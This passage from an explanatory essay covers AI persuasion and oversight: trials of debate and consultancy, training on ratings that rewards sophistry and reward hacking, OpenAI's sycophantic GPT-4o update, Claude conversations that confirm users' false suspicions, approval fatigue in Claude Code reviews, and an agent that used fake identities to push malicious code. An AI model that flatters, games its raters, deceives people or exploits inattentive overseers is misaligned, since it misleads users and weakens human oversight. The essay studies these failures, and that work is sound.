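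The last two rows of the table suggest that the AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how quickly. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the experimenters limited the AI to the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. That is a correlation among only 13 averages, but the experiment that slowed the AI down supports it.

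The gain per claim shrank as the number of claims grew. Going from 12 to 37 claims added 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each doubling. A judge who multiplied every new claim into her odds would be moved much more, so these participants look more like the people who underreacted to the number of cards than like the judge with ten copies. The trial doesn't show how many of the claims were independent, and a repeated point counts as a new claim if its wording makes a new checkable statement.

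Participants were poor at recognising false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' feeling that the persuader had made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, so a persuasive AI need not be inaccurate.

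The researchers recontacted participants 5 to 10 months later. Among the 2,782 who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading matters less when the receiver acts immediately, like an overseer who approves a proposal at the end of the conversation. In a further experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence compared with the neutral chat, and canvassers from a firm that had collected for the charity raised them by 7 pence. When participants had a second opportunity to donate about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

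### People judging an AI's case

Trials of consultancy and debate use questions with a right answer that the judge doesn't know, whereas attitudes to policies have no correct value. In consultancy, one AI argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can question it. In debate, two copies of an AI argue for opposite answers. Researchers test both methods as ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

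The newest results with human judges come from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). In five experiments, 507 people judged claims about little-known science and technology, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Claude Opus 4.5 argued about the claims in three turns of up to 100 words. The experimenters balanced each group so that about half of the judges started with the wrong general idea of the topic.

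| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related claim | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant, and the changes in the other two are not. Debate helped, but it raised judges' accuracy to only 58 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. Judging by the percentages, the debate group also seems to have had only about 90 people. They began well below the consultancy group, so part of their improvement may be a return to the usual level. Judges who were at least 75 percent confident after the debate were right 74 percent of the time.

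Groups of judges who discussed a debate were equally accurate before and after the discussion, and counting their separate votes gave the best result in the experiments. This fits the advantage of collecting opinions before people influence one another. The benefit of debate did not carry over reliably to AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but it lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 percent, a fall just short of statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72 to 48 percent.

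Earlier trials with people suggest the same. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 assessed factual claims about it. Debate made them more accurate than consultancy did, and brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. Consultants who agreed with a judge tended to entrench the judge's view whether or not it was right, and judges often resisted consultants who disagreed with them. Debate helped judges with mainstream views more than sceptical judges, who were more often mistaken.

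The results for consultancy matter most for an overseer with a single advisor. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that, when people acted as consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant hid the relevant evidence. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 comparison of language models as consultants, in which judges agreed more with the stronger models and were less accurate as a result. In debate, by contrast, making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, according to Carro and colleagues' review of the same literature. That advantage depended on the debaters having a text that the judge couldn't see. When the debaters and the judge had the same information, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly.

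### Training on approval

A consultant that learns from its judges' verdicts is like a prosecutor who searches for a judge's bias. Developers create a similar situation when they train language models on human ratings. A 2024 experiment on "unintended sophistry" gave an early measurement of the effect. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that human evaluators scored the model 9.4 points higher after the training, while its true performance fell by 1.8. The model had learned to produce answers that looked right to the people who rated them.

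A follow-up paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), found that training on feedback raised the share of responses with top ratings by 48 percent, to more than 80 percent. In a test on selling products, the training also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading with true statements. The prosecutor paltered when he truthfully explained only a test that the defendant had failed.

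*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tests debate as a remedy. In ordinary training with an AI judge, accuracy declined while the judge's scores kept rising, and the model learned tricks such as inserting comments that imitated the judge. The paper reports that when a second model argued against the first, accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was about 2 percentage points higher than in ordinary training, which closed some 45 percent of the gap to training with verified answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also studies the use of debate to help weaker models score stronger ones for training. Both experiments used models as judges, and Carro and colleagues found that people and models respond to debate differently, so neither experiment shows what a human judge would have rewarded.

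### Language models as strategic senders

A model can be persuasive without knowing any theory of persuasion, but some researchers have tested whether models can also reason like the sender in that theory. *Information Bargaining* (2025) checked five models in 62 settings that theorists had already solved. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, which write out long chains of reasoning before answering, matched the theory well enough for the experimenters to use them in further games.

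Most of these tests also use models as receivers, and models vary in how well they stand in for people. In *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (2025), which puts the prosecutor's method into ordinary dialogue, large models accepted fewer proposals and filtered out weak attempts, while small ones accepted too readily. Telling a model to be very rational did not help if it could not do the calculation. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) asked 45 people to rate how models' beliefs changed during persuasion dialogues, and they judged the first change to be in the right direction in 77 percent of cases. In the Old Bailey games, Cheng and colleagues found that models came close to Bayesian beliefs by default but were sensitive to the order of evidence. When weak evidence followed strong evidence, the models became much less willing to convict, even when the prompt asked for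 Bayesian updating.

Better simulations would let a developer test a persuasive strategy before anyone saw it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) describes a simulated listener that splits each message into separate claims and updates a network of connected beliefs after each one. A sender with an accurate model of this kind could predict which early claim would make a later one easier to accept.

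### Beliefs measured against Bayes' rule

To measure how far an AI advisor can push people beyond the Bayesian limit, an experiment needs a question with a known answer, a known rule that generates the advice, a record of people's beliefs and an AI that is trying to steer them. The radiology study has the first three, with the rule estimated from data, but CheXpert wasn't trying to steer anyone. In the persuasion trials the sender was trying to steer people, but the questions had no correct answer. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx use a different benchmark for such questions in DeliberationBench, a trial in which 4,088 Americans discussed 65 policy proposals with six language models. They compare the participants' changes of opinion with those of people who took part in organised public deliberations. This tests whether an AI's influence is legitimate, in the sense that it moves people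 as informed discussion would, but it doesn't give a limit on how far a sender can move them.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. Those who received feedback confirming their guesses became 9.5 points more confident, and those who received disconfirming feedback became 20.6 points less confident. Confirmation also made people less likely to find the rule. An ordinary GPT model raised confidence about as much as one instructed to confirm guesses. A Bayesian who knew that the feedback would fit any guess would not have become more confident. The increase of about 10 points therefore measures the error from misjudging how the chatbot chooses its feedback, whether or not people apply Bayes' rule correctly to what they believe about it.

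Other work compares people's trust in an AI with Bayesian learning about its accuracy. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants learned after each trial whether the AI had been right. A Bayesian would change her belief by the gap between the outcome and her prior belief, divided by the number of cases her experience amounts to, including the new one. If she thinks the AI is right half of the time, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen ten cases, one correct answer should take her to 54.5 percent. Researchers have to estimate that firmness from participants' answers to hypothetical questions. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), which re-examines such data, had to assume a firmness of ten cases in its Bayesian benchmark where those answers gave no usable figure.

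Consultancy trials could provide a sharper test with little change. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the judge understands how a consultant chooses its arguments. If she is Bayesian, the consultation cannot, on average, move her belief away from the true answer, even when the consultant argues for the false one. If consultants who argue for false answers do move judges away from the truth on average, the judges are either misreading the consultant's strategy or updating wrongly. Showing half of the judges a summary of how the consultant argued in past cases, both when its answer was true and when it was false, would help separate the two explanations.

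In the laboratory game with red and blue balls, a sender can win at most two thirds of rounds against Bayesian receivers, so the game would directly measure any excess over that limit. No published trial seems to have put a language model trained for persuasion in the sender's role, let it talk freely to people about the draw, and counted how often it won.

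## Records of AI advisors in use

In persuasion trials, experimenters tell the AI what to argue for, but deployed chatbots seldom get such instructions. Their developers train them to be useful and to please users, and keep records of their use. These records cover real decisions and a great many users, but the developers choose which findings to publish.

### An update that pleased too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account.

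OpenAI trains its models partly by having them answer prompts and scoring each answer with several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

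An invented example shows how a change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings carry 20 percent of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, at 0.72 to 0.66. If they carry 40 percent, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.64. Training then starts to favour flattering answers that the model could already write.

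OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it. Its standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. A trial that depends on users' approval is a poor check on a model trained on users' approval, because both favour the same mistakes. By treating the trial as confirmation, OpenAI was in effect counting evidence from one source twice.

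This explanation fits the experiments in which training on human ratings raised a model's scores while its accuracy fell. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment, and its account includes no measurement of how much more agreeable the model became or how it would have behaved without the new signal.

### Flattery and dependence in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest on their potential to distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement with the AI's, or lead her to hand over decisions that depend on her own values. The table combines the paper's results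 with approximate figures from Anthropic's published summary.

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Moderate or severe cases made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. About one conversation in 2,500 showed severe dependence, in which the user seemed unable to get through the day without the AI. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that could severely distort someone's beliefs.

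The rates for severe cases are rough. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the model's grades fell within one level of a human's, but a moderate case graded as severe would pass that test, and moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. If the model graded one moderate case in ten as severe, such errors could account for about half of the severe cases in the first row. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating the figures as precise.

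Claude distorted users' beliefs mostly by agreeing with them. It seldom made things up, but it often used words like "CONFIRMED" to endorse what users already suspected, for example that relatives or intelligence services were persecuting them. Users typically asked for this confirmation, built on it and came back for more, and most of these conversations grew more extreme.

A user who counts each confirmation as fresh evidence, like the judge who read ten copies of one report, could become nearly certain of a false suspicion. But the transcripts don't show how sure users were before or after the conversation, or what they would have believed without Claude. A person who already feared surveillance might have found support for that fear elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message Claude had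 written. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent. They think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret something rarely return to the same conversation to say so. But some users may have already held their false beliefs, which would make the first rate too high as a measure of Claude's effect.

### What users' ratings reward

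Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion had an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share fell well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their own values, but stayed above average when they had adopted a false belief and seemed to have acted on it.

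This difference matters for a receiver who protects herself by tracking how her decisions turn out. A user who loses a friend after sending a message that doesn't sound like her can see that the advice was bad, but a user who comes to believe in a conspiracy judges the advice by that belief, so it still looks good to her. A developer who trains on her rating then rewards the answer that misled her.

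The ratings don't show that people would have preferred the misleading answer to an honest one, because each person rated only the conversation they had. The ratings also come only from people who chose to give them. In these data, the potential for distortion became more common over the year and rose sharply around June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model, the users or the kind of people who leave ratings had changed.

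Instead of training directly on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people prefer and scores new answers on that basis. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite distortion, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. The chosen answers were distorting about as often as randomly selected ones would have been. This is better than the raw ratings would suggest, but relying on this model alone would not remove the problem.

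### How often people approve an agent's requests

An AI agent that acts on a user's behalf gives its overseer many small decisions to make. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests but rejected 39 percent of the whole plans that Claude Code presented.

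A high approval rate is weak evidence of careful review. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses exactly the dangerous commands approves 99.9 percent, and someone who never reads them might approve just as many. Approving without reading can even be rational for a Bayesian if reading takes time and she has good reason to think that danger is rare. The 39 percent figure shows that users push back on some requests, but a user who rejects a plan may only want a different one.

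To measure how well people review requests, an experimenter has to know which requests they should refuse. Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. People who have seen many harmless commands come to expect the next one to be harmless, just as they come to trust an advisor in critical cases because of its record on routine ones.

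These figures allow a rough estimate of how much an approval lowers the chance that a command is dangerous. Suppose reviewers approve 97 percent of safe commands, as users did for requests in general, and 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, as the testers did. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, then about 0.9 in 1,000 approved commands are dangerous. An approval therefore lowers the chance of danger by about a tenth. After 50 requests, it lowers the chance by about 2 percent. The estimate mixes two groups of people, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects, though they knew they were being evaluated.

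Anthropic published these results to explain why a second AI model, instead of the user, would now review Claude Code's actions by default. That model blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with automatic review involved serious harm that the user hadn't asked for. Users chose which kind of session to run, so differences in their work may explain part of that gap. The planted-command study is better evidence because both reviewers faced the same commands, but it comes from a company arguing for its own product.

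As people gain experience with an AI agent, they let it work without approval more often and also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. Over a similar span, the share of turns (stretches of work between a user's messages) in which users interrupted it rose from 5 to about 9 percent. Anthropic infers that experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead.

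The data fit that reading but don't establish it. Many interruptions had nothing to do with catching a bad action. About a third supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent happened because Claude was slow or doing too much. Users who reach 750 sessions are the ones who liked the tool enough to stay. Some of their trust may be deserved. Among Anthropic's staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

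Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the loss of attention "approval fatigue". The biases in the formal models distort how an overseer reads the evidence, but a tired overseer doesn't read it, so an agent that wanted her approval wouldn't need to persuade her.

### Planned and selected exploitation

A system plans to exploit a bias if it predicts how a person will react to a message and chooses the message for that reason, as the prosecutor does. Training or testing can produce the same messages without a plan. If a developer keeps the answers people approve of, some of them will have won approval because of a bias, even if no part of the system represents that bias. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the GPT-4o case describes sycophancy as answers that "exploit quirks in the human evaluators" instead of improving.

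The records mainly support selection as the explanation. OpenAI traced GPT-4o's behaviour to its reward signals, and nothing in its account suggests that the model was pursuing an aim of its own. Claude mostly agreed with whatever users already believed, whereas a sender like the prosecutor would push different people towards the same conclusion. Anthropic stresses that users weren't "being passively manipulated", since they asked for verdicts and scripts and Claude supplied them. That accurately describes who started the exchanges, but a user who asks "am I crazy?" wants a true answer and is still misled if Claude agrees regardless of the facts.

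Training on ratings can select strongly without a plan because the ratings come from a very large number of people. It tends to favor responses that exploit biases many users share, while a planner could also exploit one person's peculiarities.

There is much less evidence of planning. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent under test had used invented online identities to press a software maintainer to approve malicious code, and that the maintainer refused. The identities seemed independent but had a single source, as in the theory of correlated messages. The maintainer could examine the code instead of relying on their claims, but an overseer who has only the advisor's word can't make that check. The institute's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, leaves it uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.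 The agent evidently chose deception as a means to its goal, but it may have thought the whole exchange was part of the test.

Conversation records would probably not reveal a more careful planner. In the prosecutor's best scheme, an incriminating report on an innocent defendant looks exactly like one on a guilty defendant, so the scheme can be detected only by comparing many reports with the facts. Developers have the conversations, but they seldom know whether a user's suspicions were true or whether her partner was at fault.
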